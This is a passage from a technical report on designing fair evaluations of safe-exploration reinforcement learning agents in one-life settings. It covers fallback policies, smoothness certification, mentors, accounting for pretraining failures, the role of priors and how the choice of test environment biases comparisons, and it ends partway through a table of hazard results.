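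Some methods stretch a safe policy further, in a way that matters for one-life runs. According to Liaw and Plaut, methods with a safe fallback generally also assume that no single step can violate the constraint by more than a bounded amount, and that the fallback meets the constraint with a known amount to spare. The agent can use up the spare amount on aggressive exploration. Suppose the cost limit is 0.05 per episode, the safe policy costs 0.01, and no episode can cost more than 1. The agent may then do anything it likes in 4 per cent of episodes, because its expected cost is at most

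0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.0496

A CMDP counts this as zero constraint violation, even if each unit of cost is a fatal accident.

**The option to abstain** also meets the first need, and on its own it produces only the agent that opens no doors.

**Smoothness between nearby states** meets the second need. Consider a rover that tips over on any slope steeper than 25 degrees. The hazard function is the slope at each position, and the rover knows that it changes by at most 4 degrees per metre. The sensor reads 15 degrees where the rover stands and is accurate to within 1 degree, so the slope there is at most 16. At a position d metres away it is at most

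16 + 4d

which stays within 25 as long as d is no more than 2.25. A spot 2 metres away has a slope of 24 degrees at worst, so the rover can certify it as safe without having been there. It cannot certify a spot 3 metres away, where the slope could be 28 degrees, although that spot may be perfectly safe. If the rover drives the 2 metres and reads 12 degrees, it can certify everything within 3 metres of its new position. If it reads 23, it can certify only the next 25 centimetres. It slows down as it nears danger, and it never has to tip over to find out where the danger is.

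Turchetta and colleagues use the same rule, written as a safety margin that must stay above zero. Their lower bound on the margin comes from a statistical model, so their guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. They also require that the agent can get back from each new state.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, apply the smoothness assumption to movement instead. They assume that similar actions from similar states lead to similar places, so each observed move limits where an untried move could end. The agent makes the untried move only if every possible destination is already known to be safe. This guarantees safety in a deterministic environment, provided the Lipschitz constants are right. Constants that are too large only make exploration less efficient, as Bıyık and colleagues note,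 but constants that are too small can lead to a failure. If the rover's slope could really change by 8 degrees per metre, the spot it had certified 2 metres away might have a slope of 32 degrees.

The agent must also be able to measure the quantity that varies smoothly. If it can observe only whether it is alive or dead, it can't tell from a safe square how close it is to failure. On the twelve-square grid from the start of this report, a harmless square is right next to a fatal one.

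**Non-fatal warnings** supply that kind of reading. A motor gets hot before it burns out, and a robot tilts before it falls. A warning breaks the deadlock by making two lookalike environments look different before the fatal action. The agent still has to know what the warning means. In a one-life run, it can learn that the motor heats up under load, but it cannot find the burnout temperature by experiment because burning out the motor would end the run.

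**A helper** can supply almost any missing information, if the agent knows when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the hazard is smooth. In the paper's construction, the inputs fall into many separate sections, and advice about one section is no use in another. Each mistake carries a tiny risk, but the risks add up. With L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million steps, an agent that guesses in nearly every section is wrong about half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per mistake, so its chance of surviving is about 4 in a million.

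More is possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by ordinary means. In that case, Plaut, Zhu and Russell have an algorithm that asks the mentor only occasionally and whenever an input is unlike those it has already asked about. Both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to environments with irreversible actions and no resets, where the agent also has to earn reward. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

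Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. It also earned more than Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. But the mentor knew where every trap was, and none of the other agents had access to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the value of a helper, but little evidence about which agent explores better unaided.

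### Are real hazards unmarked?

In practice, fatal options often look different from safe ones. Cliffs are visible, and failing machines usually vibrate or overheat first. A benchmark made up only of doors that look identical, some of them fatal, would also be useless for comparing exploration methods, because every method that opens a door would face the same risk.

A cue helps only an agent that can observe it and knows what it means. Suppose the fatal door among 100 is warm and the others are cold. An agent that feels the temperature and knows that warmth means danger never fails. An agent that observes only the door numbers fails 1 per cent of the time. A third agent feels the temperature without knowing what it means, but seeks out unusual observations because they are informative, so it chooses the warm door and fails every time. If the fatal door is warm only nine times in ten, even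 the first agent fails in 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.1 per cent of runs.

People read such cues well partly because they were protected while they learned. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings safe enough for most mistakes to be recoverable, so that the child can learn which risks to avoid later. A newly initialised agent with a camera has not had that chance to learn, so it does not recognise a cliff edge in its images as dangerous.

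The available cues are therefore part of the benchmark, and the evaluator has to state them along with the failure rule. The statement should cover which signals come before a failure and how reliable they are, which agents receive them, how smooth the hazard is, whether there is a helper, and whether some action is always safe. It should also cover how each agent can use this information. For example, a tabular agent given the rover's slope readings could not certify any neighbouring position as safe, because it learns about each state separately.

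## Accounting for what each agent knows at the start

Before its scored run begins, an agent usually already has safe fallbacks, warning signs and limits on how fast a hazard can change. On the dry grid, adding a ready-made filter took Q-learning from almost never surviving to always surviving. An evaluator therefore needs to list what each agent had at its first step, and what it took to obtain that knowledge, before crediting an exploration method with a good survival record.

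### Drawing up the table

The list works best as a table with a column for each agent and a row for each kind of starting knowledge: the prior, any model of the dynamics (how the state changes in response to an action), hazard labels, offline data recorded before the run, pretrained policies, filters, and the state encoding (the form in which the agent receives the state). Tuned settings also need a row, because earlier agents may have failed during the tuning. In each cell, the evaluator writes what the agent received and how many failures occurred in producing it, counting real and simulated failures separately.

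Failures made while acquiring an agent's initial knowledge are easy to overlook. For example, a designer who can see the map of the grid can write the filter that blocks its three fatal moves without running the agent at all. Without the map, a designer might run Q-learning until it has made all three fatal moves, then write the same filter. If each failure destroys a robot, the second designer has lost three robots before the scored run starts.

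### Failures before the count begins

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) tested an agent on a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, both of which soon fail without active control. The agent learned one policy for reaching target positions and switched to a separate safety policy when it estimated that returning to a stable state would take too long. Some runs had no mistakes. The most in any run was 27 across 12 cart-pole runs of 500,000 steps each, and 7 across nine drone runs of a million steps each.

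By then, the safety policy had trained for 2 million steps on the cart-pole or 2.5 million on the drone, and the figures of 27 and 7 exclude that phase. Pretraining began with 5,000 random actions, and random actions make both machines fail. If random cart-pole episodes lasted 50 steps on average, those 5,000 steps alone would include 100 failures, nearly four times the total in the worst scored run.

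Those failures are harmless because a simulated pole can fall any number of times. Someone with a good simulator and one expensive drone could reasonably accept this exchange. However, the safety policy was pretrained on the same simulated machines used in the scored runs, whereas a real drone would differ from its simulator.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained cautious policies in simulators whose dynamics were deliberately wrong, then let their algorithm, SOOPER, continue learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost the cautious policy would still incur. If the total reaches the cost limit, the cautious policy takes over. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER eventually earned roughly twice the reward of the policy it started from and stayed within the cost limit throughout.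 Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is itself safe under the true dynamics, so an evaluator who relies on the guarantee has to check how that policy was produced.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps of a robot navigation task. A policy can hardly learn which places are unsafe from a recording with no unsafe steps. If the recorded robot was unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps, the rate that a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows, the recording contains 50,000 unsafe steps. The table should include them even if another laboratory collected the data years earlier.

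A simulator can also help during the scored run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compared two filters for a simulated car, both of which used a fallback policy learned in a simulator. The approximate filter checked each proposed action against a learned estimate of safety. The valid filter simulated the action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. The valid filter had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. The approximate filter had some, but fewer than the two unfiltered algorithms. If the simulator matches the environment exactly, the valid filter in effect tries each action in a copy of the environment first, and crashes there don't count toward the score.

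Some agents are given the equations of motion at the start. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows these equations and has a small region in which a controller provably keeps the machine safe. Their framework, PS2-RL, learns a backup policy that steers the machine back to this region. It then replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that leaves a safe recovery available. After training, the agent never left the safe set in 10,000 test episodes of a lane-keeping task. CPO, a constrained algorithm that does not use the equations, was safe in 64 per cent of its episodes. Most of that gap probably comes from the equations rather than from how the two agents learn.

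Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, gave their agent written safety rules for a simulated city. The agent chose among four ready-made manoeuvres, called options, each of which drives to the next junction in one direction. A critic learned how likely each option was to finish safely, and the agent chose the unsafe ones less often. The critic either trained beforehand or started learning along with the agent. They tested both versions on a map where the car sometimes repeats its last move by inertia. For every 100 violations by an agent that used the same options with a Lagrangian penalty, the agent with the untrained critic had 20 and the agent with the pretrained critic had 1. Ascari and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during the critic's pretraining. On this scale, pretraining prevents 19 violations,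 so for a single run it reduces the total only if it caused fewer than 19 itself.

The table below sets out what the five systems had at the start.

| | Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | Wendl and colleagues | *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* | Yun and colleagues | Ascari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over environments | None | A set of plausible dynamics models | None | None | None |
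| Dynamics model | Simulator, for pretraining | Learned from a simulator or recorded data | Simulator | Exact equations | None |
| Hazard labels | A signal that rises as failure gets closer | A cost for each step | A measure of distance from failure | A formula for the safe set | Safety rules and sensors for the four adjacent squares |
| Offline data | None | 2 million steps in one experiment | None | None | Driving data for the pretrained critic |
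| Pretrained policy | Safety policy | Cautious policy | Fallback policy | Backup policy | None, but four ready-made options |
| Filter | Switches to the safety policy | Switches to the cautious policy | Overrides unsafe actions | Substitutes the nearest permitted action | Makes unsafe options less likely |
| State encoding | Position, angle and speed | State variables or camera images | More than 40 readings | 3 or 10 state variables | Coordinates and whether it is school time |
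| Where earlier failures could occur | Simulator | Simulator or data collection | Simulator | Simulator | Pretraining of the critic |

### Good and bad copies of the same knowledge

Two agents with the same entry in a table like this may still differ greatly in what they know. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four separate safety policies for the cart-pole and used each in three runs. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Every mistake occurred while the safety policy was in control, so the agent had detected the danger but reacted too late. Just before a typical failure, the agent's several estimates of the danger differed sharply, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such states.

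If the researchers had trained only one safety policy and used it in all 12 runs, they might have reported a perfect record or a rather poor one. Either way, the runs might have agreed quite well, giving false confidence in the result. Repeating the scored run shows how much the results depend on luck in exploration. The evaluator also has to repeat the pretraining to see how much they depend on luck in the starting knowledge.

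Better knowledge can improve an agent's performance without reducing its failures, so counting failures alone can miss the benefit. Yun and colleagues also tested PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy instead of the learned one. Both versions were safe in every lane-keeping test episode. But the learned policy could recover from more states, which let the agent follow its target path more closely. Its typical sideways error was 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 metres with the hand-designed policy.

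### State encoding as an advantage

The encoding determines which situations an agent can tell apart, but people tend to treat it as part of the environment rather than as something the agent knows. In *AIXIjs*, Q-learning and Thompson sampling both searched a 10 × 10 maze for the one square that dispensed a reward. The agents could sense adjacent walls but did not receive their coordinates. Many squares have the same walls around them, so Q-learning treated different places as a single state. The Thompson-sampling agent had a map of the maze and could keep track of its position, so it only had to learn which square held the dispenser.

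Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. *AIXIjs* acknowledges that Q-learning confuses places in this maze, but concludes that random exploration is ineffective there. That may well be true, although the experiment cannot confirm it, because Q-learning lacked a map and coordinates as well as a better way to explore.

An encoding with less information can also reduce failures. On the twelve-square grid, a tabular agent that knows its exact square must fail three times to record every fatal move. If the agent can sense only which sides of its square touch the outer wall, the two inner squares of the middle row look identical, because neither touches a wall. Moving down is fatal from both, and they share a table entry, so the agent learns about both from one failure and needs only two failures for the whole grid. It can still learn the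 best route, because the same move is right wherever two squares on that route look alike.

This advantage depends on the layout. If the goal were in column 3 of the bottom row instead of column 4, moving down would be fatal from one inner square but win from the other. The agent would have a single entry for both moves, so it could never learn to make only the good one.

The city used by Ascari and colleagues poses a similar problem. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent receives its row, its column and a marker for school time. Without the marker, a tabular critic's estimate for an option that is safe only outside school time would settle near 0.5, although the correct value is always close to 0 or 1. The agent would then either accept the risk and fail about half the time, or refuse it and avoid a road that is safe outside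 school time.

Ascari and colleagues also ran their method with both a tabular critic and a neural one on the same map. On the larger map, the table has

43 × 43 × 2 × 4 = 14,792

entries, one for each combination of row, column, school time and option. The neural critic receives the same three inputs, but a single observation can change its estimates for many squares at once. Because the rules, the options and the rest of the algorithm stay the same, this is a much cleaner test of generalisation than a comparison between Q-learning and a neural safe-RL agent. Each critic does need its own learning settings, so those could still account for part of any difference.

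### Three fair designs

One fair design gives every agent the same starting knowledge. Wendl and colleagues did this by starting SOOPER and three competing algorithms from the same cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget on all five tasks with altered dynamics, and it earned at least as much reward as any competitor that also stayed within budget. The shared starting policy cannot explain this result, so the experiment compares how well each algorithm uses a cautious policy. SOOPER keeps the policy as a fallback throughout training, while a standard constrained algorithm only starts from it and may lose its caution during training.

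Equal knowledge is harder to arrange when agents store it in different forms. Suppose the Bayesian agent starts with Beta(1, 99) for the wet square, so that it expects a slide 1 per cent of the time. The evaluator can give Q-learning the same expectation by writing the matching return into its table. From the wet square, the remaining return is 8 after a safe crossing and −100 after a slide, so the entry for crossing should be

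0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.92

After one safe crossing, the Bayesian agent's estimate of the risk falls only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. With a step size of 0.5 and correct values for the later squares, the Q-learning entry rises to 7.46, which corresponds to a risk of 0.5 per cent. Both agents started with the same estimate, but only the Bayesian agent's prior gave it the weight of about 100 observations. A much smaller step size would bring the two estimates closer together but slow learning everywhere else.

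Another fair design lets each agent use whatever knowledge it normally has, provided the evaluator publishes the full table, including what that knowledge took to obtain. This suits a buyer choosing between complete systems. It doesn't show which agent explores better, because the winner may have had more extensive preparation. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' main comparison is of this kind, since the standard algorithm in it had no safety policy. That algorithm reached about 98 per cent of its cart-pole targets, against 70 per cent for the safer agent, so the buyer also has to decide how much performance to give up to avoid mistakes.

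Whether preparation reduces total failures also depends on how often its result is reused. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* notes that a designer needs to build a filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure do not change. Suppose building a filter causes 100 failures and the filtered agent then fails 5 times per task, while an agent that learns from scratch fails 30 times per task. After n tasks the totals are 100 + 5n and 30n, which are equal at four tasks, so the filter reduces total failures from the fifth task onwards. If the failures from building the filter are all simulated and the others are real, the filtered agent has fewer real failures from the first task.

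Evaluators who cannot equalise what the agents know at the start can at least give the competing method an advantage. Yun and colleagues gave MPS, a competing method that also depends on being able to recover, more recovery time than their own agent, PS2-RL. On a drone manoeuvre, both were safe in every test episode, but the typical position error was 1.99 metres for MPS and 0.59 metres for PS2-RL. The extra time given to MPS makes this result more convincing, though the comparison does not show how much the learned backup policy contributed.

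Separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its initial knowledge requires a crossed design, which runs every algorithm with every level of knowledge. *AIXIjs* did this on a small scale with three agents that explore to gain knowledge and ignore reward. The Kullback–Leibler agent looks for observations that will change its beliefs, while the Square and Shannon agents look for observations they consider improbable. Each agent ran with two models: one included a map and the fact that there was exactly one dispenser, and the other required it to learn about every square separately. The figures are the average percentage of the maze that each agent had explored after 200 steps.

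| Agent | Map and one dispenser known | Every square learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2 | 98.8 |
| Square | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| Shannon | 65.9 | 72.7 |

All three agents explored more when they knew less. With the more informed model, an agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn, so it no longer searched deliberately. Judged only by the left-hand column, the Square and Shannon agents look practically the same, but with the other model they were 14 points apart. *AIXIjs* suggests that part of this gap may come from the Shannon agent's trouble with planning rather than from a difference in what the two agents look for.

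Not every cell of a crossed design can be filled. In *AIXIjs*, for instance, Thompson sampling could not run with the less informed model, because Thompson sampling draws an environment from a weighted list, which that model does not keep. The evaluator should leave such a cell empty and explain why, rather than fill it with a modified agent under the same name.

### Separating the prior from the exploration rule

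The wet square is simple enough for an example that combines each prior with each exploration strategy under exact rules. Suppose crossing it leads to a slide 1 per cent of the time, and each agent has a one-life run of 100 episodes. One pair of agents starts with Beta(1, 1) and the other with Beta(1, 99), whose expected risk matches the true 1 per cent. In each pair, one agent is greedy and the other uses Thompson sampling. The table gives the probability of surviving all 100 episodes.

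| Prior | Greedy | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 100% | about 95% |
| Beta(1, 99) | about 37% | about 40% |

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the greedy agent never crosses, and Thompson sampling crosses about five times per run on average. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the greedy agent crosses in every episode, so its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰. Thompson sampling has about an 84 per cent chance of crossing in the first episode, and this chance rises with each safe crossing. It makes about 92 crossings in a full run.

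Changing the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 99) lowers survival by 63 percentage points for the greedy agent and about 55 for Thompson sampling. Changing the exploration rule changes survival by at most 5 points. Thompson sampling is riskier than the greedy rule with Beta(1, 1) but slightly safer with Beta(1, 99), because with that prior it sometimes avoids a crossing that the greedy agent always makes.

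A researcher who gives the agents different priors could wrongly conclude that one strategy is far safer, when nearly all of the difference in survival comes from the prior. If the researcher tested only the greedy agent with Beta(1, 1) and Thompson sampling with Beta(1, 99), the survival rates would be 100 and 40 per cent, and Thompson sampling would seem far more dangerous. Thompson sampling would seem far safer if the priors were swapped, because the rates would then be 37 per cent for the greedy agent and 95 per cent for Thompson sampling.

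The accurate prior leads to more deaths because the agents maximise the expected return of a single episode. At a risk of 1 per cent, the middle route has an expected return of 4.92 per episode, against 4 for the top route, so crossing is the right choice for an agent that considers one episode at a time. Neither rule takes into account that a slide also ends every later episode.

### Is it unfair to take the prior away?

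A supporter of Bayesian methods could object that a Bayesian agent is useful because it can use what people already know, and that a test with an uninformative prior takes that knowledge away. On this view, the test is like evaluating a safe-RL agent without its safety mechanism.

The objection has considerable merit. A Bayesian agent can accept a statement such as "slides happen about once in 100 crossings, and we are fairly sure of that" and revise it sensibly, whereas the Q-learning agent could use only half of it. This ability is part of the Bayesian method and should count in its favour, but a comparison that used only Beta(1, 1) would not show it.

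But an agent's ability to use a prior is separate from the quality of that prior. *AIXIjs* gave a Bayesian agent a prior under which the squares next to it were very probably traps. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run because it expected a larger penalty for moving than for waiting, so it never found out that it was wrong. In a one-life test, it would have had a perfect survival record and no positive reward. Underestimating the danger is worse. If the wet square caused a slide half the time, a greedy agent with Beta(1, 99) would still cross from the first episode, and fewer than 1 in 100 copies would survive seven crossings. All these agents use their priors correctly, but they differ in how much the person who wrote the prior knew.

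An evaluator also cannot remove the prior completely. Beta(1, 1) was pessimistic enough to keep the greedy agent from crossing, even though it may look neutral. The evaluator should therefore run several priors, including at least one that is concentrated on a wrong value.

The comparison with safe RL supports testing agents without their usual advantages, as long as that isn't the only test. Yun and colleagues removed the layer that corrects unsafe actions from a trained PS2-RL drone agent, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 per cent to zero. When they added the layer only after training, every episode was safe again, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when the agent had trained with it. The first result doesn't mean that PS2-RL is unsafe, since no one would use it without the layer. Together, the results show that the safety comes from the layer, and that training with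 it improves performance rather than safety. A Bayesian agent should be tested in the same way, first with the prior its designers would use, reporting what it took to obtain that prior, and then in further tests that show how much of its record depends on the prior.

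## Choosing environments that do not settle the result in advance

Whether a prior is accurate depends on the environments the agent meets. Beta(1, 99) was accurate for the wet square when one crossing in 100 led to a slide, but badly wrong when half of them did. So an evaluator who picks the test environments also picks which agents will look well prepared, often without meaning to. This happens mainly through how common the hazards are, how much damage they do, and whether an agent can see them.

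### A bandit with a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose result depends almost entirely on how frequent the hazard is. The experiment uses a bandit, a task without states in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the same two options, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. Some worlds are safe. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a trap that occasionally gives −1000. The run continues after this happens.

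Their results imply that each run has 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. In a safe world, always avoiding the better arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per pull, which over 100 pulls matches their highest reported regret of 40. In a risky world, a pull of the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.3 on average. This is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3, which over 100 pulls matches their highest reported regret of 960.

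Two of the agents are Bayesian, one greedy and one using Thompson sampling, and both start with a probability that the world is risky. The third is infra-Bayesian, or more simply, a worst-case agent. It does not assign a probability to the world being risky. It compares how each arm does in the worse of the two cases and picks the better arm.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
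|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The catastrophe rate appears to be the share of runs with at least one catastrophe, since an agent that pulled the trapped arm 100 times would have at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Regret is calculated from average rewards, so it counts pulls of the wrong arm whether or not the trap was triggered. A median regret of 9.6 means one pull of the trapped arm.

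A short formula explains most of the table. Let b be the agent's current probability that the world is risky, and q its probability that a particular arm is the better-paying one. The expected reward for pulling that arm is

0.3 + (0.4 − 10b) q

If b is below 0.04, the bracket is positive and a greedy agent prefers the arm that is more likely to pay well; above 0.04, it prefers the other arm. With a prior of 99 per cent, a reward of 1 therefore suggests to the agent that it has found the trapped arm, so it switches. With a prior of 1 per cent, the agent stays on the trapped arm until a reward of −1000 reveals the trap. Half of all agents that keep pulling would receive that reward by pull 69, which roughly matches the median regret of 609.6, or about 63 pulls. In a one-life run, they would learn about the trap too late to act on it.

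In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent is so cautious that it pulls the poorer arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run.

### The share of risky worlds picks the winner

To find where the advantage changes hands, it helps to replace the learning agents with two fixed policies. One always pulls the better-paying arm and the other always avoids it. If a share α of the worlds is risky, the first policy loses 9.6α per pull on average and the second loses 0.4(1 − α). They are equal when

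9.6α = 0.4(1 − α), so α = 0.04

| Risky worlds | Average regret over 100 pulls, always pulling the better-paying arm | Average regret, always avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| 4% | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| 10% | 96 | 36 |
| 99% | 950.4 | 0.4 |

A test set of 100 worlds will favor bold exploration if 2 of them are risky and cautious exploration if 6 are. Both numbers look reasonable, and a reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell that changing four worlds would reverse it.

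The crossover also depends on the penalty for a catastrophe. If the penalty is S instead of 1000, the two policies are equal when α = 0.4 / (0.01 × S). A penalty of 100 puts the crossover at 40 per cent, and a penalty of 10,000 puts it at 0.4 per cent. Below a penalty of 40, always pulling is the better policy even if every world is risky. It is worrying that the result depends so much on the penalty, which is often an arbitrary round number in the reward function.

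Drawing the test worlds at random can also reverse the ranking of the two strategies near the crossover. If the true share of risky worlds is 3 per cent, always pulling is slightly better, but in about 18 per cent of random samples of 100 worlds, more than four are risky and avoiding comes out ahead. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of risky worlds in advance.

The result also depends on the summary statistic. The median regret of always pulling is zero until half the worlds are risky, so comparing medians would move the crossover from 4 per cent risky worlds to 50 per cent. Counting surviving runs would give no crossover, because avoiding the trapped arm is never the more dangerous choice. By that count, the worst-case agent did at least as well as the greedy Bayesian agent even in mostly safe worlds, where it had no catastrophes and the greedy agent had a catastrophe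 rate of 0.015. That difference is probably only three runs, because all the reported rates are multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 runs.

The bandit compares priors at least as much as it compares decision rules, because by the formula, a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior is clearly above 4 per cent would behave much like the worst-case agent in either kind of world. Aryal and colleagues would answer that the worst-case agent is cautious without anyone having to supply a probability, which is an advantage when nobody knows the right one. But someone still had to specify that risky worlds exist and that the trap would be on the better arm. Without that information, the worst-case agent would have settled on the trapped arm like the others.

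### Including a wrong prior on purpose

Aryal and colleagues tested a wrong prior only in mostly risky worlds, where the agent underestimated the danger. The formula gives an estimate for the opposite error. In mostly safe worlds, a greedy Bayesian agent with a 99 per cent prior would avoid the better arm, so its median regret should be close to the worst-case agent's 39.6. Overestimating the danger would add about 39 to the median regret, whereas underestimating it added 600. An evaluator should test both errors, because testing only the error that adds more regret makes the agent look more fragile than it is.

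A useful mismatch condition puts the agent's prior and the true share of risky worlds on opposite sides of the point where the agent's decision changes. A large error in the prior may not do this. If 99 per cent of worlds are risky, an agent with a prior of 50 per cent still prefers the same arm as it would with the correct prior. But a prior of 3 per cent when the true share is 5 per cent reverses the preference, even though the error is much smaller.

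At the other extreme, the evaluator may draw the test worlds from the same distribution as the Bayesian agent's prior. This decides the result in advance, even though it looks neutral. A Bayes-optimal agent by definition has the highest average return over worlds drawn from its prior, so no competitor can beat it on that measure. Real Bayesian agents only approximate the optimal plan, so the test mostly measures how good the approximation is.

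An evaluator comparing Bayesian agents may want to give them all the same prior and the correct updates, so that they differ only in how they approximate planning. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) did this on a standard chain task, using three priors in turn. Under the most informative prior, the agents knew everything except a single slip probability that applied everywhere. Under the next, each action had its own slip probability. Under the least informative, the agents had to learn about every state-action pair separately. Methods that add a reward bonus for uncertain actions generally did about as well as the others, but they did better under the least informative prior. Testing only that prior would have made them look better overall than they were.

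*Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses two distributions of problems in each experiment. Each algorithm first trains on the prior distribution, and the evaluator then draws a large number of problems from the test distribution. The prior is called "accurate" if the two distributions are the same and "inaccurate" if they differ. Earlier Bayesian comparisons had mostly used a few fixed problems, so it was unclear what population of problems their results represented. The protocol scores average reward, so an evaluator who forbids failures would also have to count them, but could separate the two distributions in the same way.

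Agents without a probability distribution can also start with wrong knowledge. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built what they call a prior from earlier tasks in the same surroundings. In practice it works as a filter. It marks actions that were bad in all the earlier tasks, and when the agent is about to explore one of them, it usually makes the agent pick something else. They derived how much this changes the probability of an unsafe exploratory action, compared with unaided epsilon-greedy exploration:

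1 − ρ (|A| C − U) / (|A| − U)

Here |A| is the number of actions, U is the number that are unsafe, ρ is the probability that the agent applies the filter, and C is the share of unsafe actions that the filter marks correctly. In a grid square with four moves, one of them fatal, and with ρ = 0.95, the value they used, a perfect filter cuts fatal exploration to 5 per cent of its level without a filter. A filter that marks half of the fatal moves cuts it only to 68 per cent, and one that marks a quarter of them has no effect. One that marks none raises it to 132 per cent, because each time it is applied it removes a harmless move and leaves the fatal one as one of three choices. An evaluator can use these figures to set up mild, moderate and severe mismatches, rather than a single "wrong" condition of unknown size.

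### Fixed layouts and shuffled ones

Moving the hazards is a simple way to make an agent's knowledge wrong. Karimpanal and colleagues used the filter from one maze as the starting point for learning a new filter in four altered mazes. In the three where they had added or removed obstacles, the old filter helped. In the fourth, where they shifted most of the obstacles two squares up and two to the right, it was slightly worse than starting from nothing. They measured prediction errors rather than collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra failures the shift would have caused.

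Whether hazards move between episodes also affects which agents can learn at all. Safety Gym changes the layout at the start of every episode because Ray and colleagues wanted to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a path. On the twelve-square grid, the two fatal squares could be drawn at random before each episode from the ten squares other than the start and the goal. The shortest route crosses two of those ten squares, and both would be harmless with probability 8/10 × 7/9, or 62 per cent. An agent that observes only its own position cannot exceed this success rate, however long it trains. An agent that sees the fatal squares can reach the goal in 43 of the 45 possible layouts, and can stay put in the other two, where the fatal squares enclose the start or the goal.

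With a fixed layout and resets, Q-learning needs only three failures to record every fatal move, and seeing the hazards is a much smaller advantage. A fixed layout therefore favours agents that memorise, whereas a shuffled layout with visible hazards favours agents that generalise. If the layout is shuffled and the hazards are invisible, neither kind of agent has an advantage, as in the corridor of identical doors.

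Neither arrangement is wrong in itself. A robot that will only work in one warehouse faces a fixed layout, and it would be odd to penalise it for learning that layout. For most one-life comparisons, a reasonable compromise is to keep the layout fixed within a run and change it between runs. A tabular agent can then use what it has learned, but a designer can't tune an agent to a particular map.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as "visible". The robots in Safety Gym sense their surroundings with a simulated lidar, and each sensor responds to only one kind of object. A robot's input therefore distinguishes hazard circles from vases before the robot has touched either. This helps a neural network recognize hazards across layouts, which a table of positions can't do. *CRAX* trained four algorithms with either sensor readings or camera images as input. With images, all four earned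 less reward and had more trouble staying within the cost limit. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a useful policy from images, not even one that ignored safety. A low score in such a test may reflect poor perception more than reckless exploration.

### Too few hazards and too many

The number of hazards can change the ranking even among agents that all have a safety mechanism. In one *CRAX* task, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target on a surface with 4, 7 or 10 hazards. The table gives each final policy's reward, with its cost per episode in brackets. A cost of 25 or more counts as unsafe. PPOSauté gives the agent its remaining cost budget, CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and FOCOPS limits how much each update can change the policy.

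| Algorithm | 4 hazards | 7 hazards | 10 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOSauté | 176.6 (6.2) | 104.2 (13.1) | 21.8 (11.6) |
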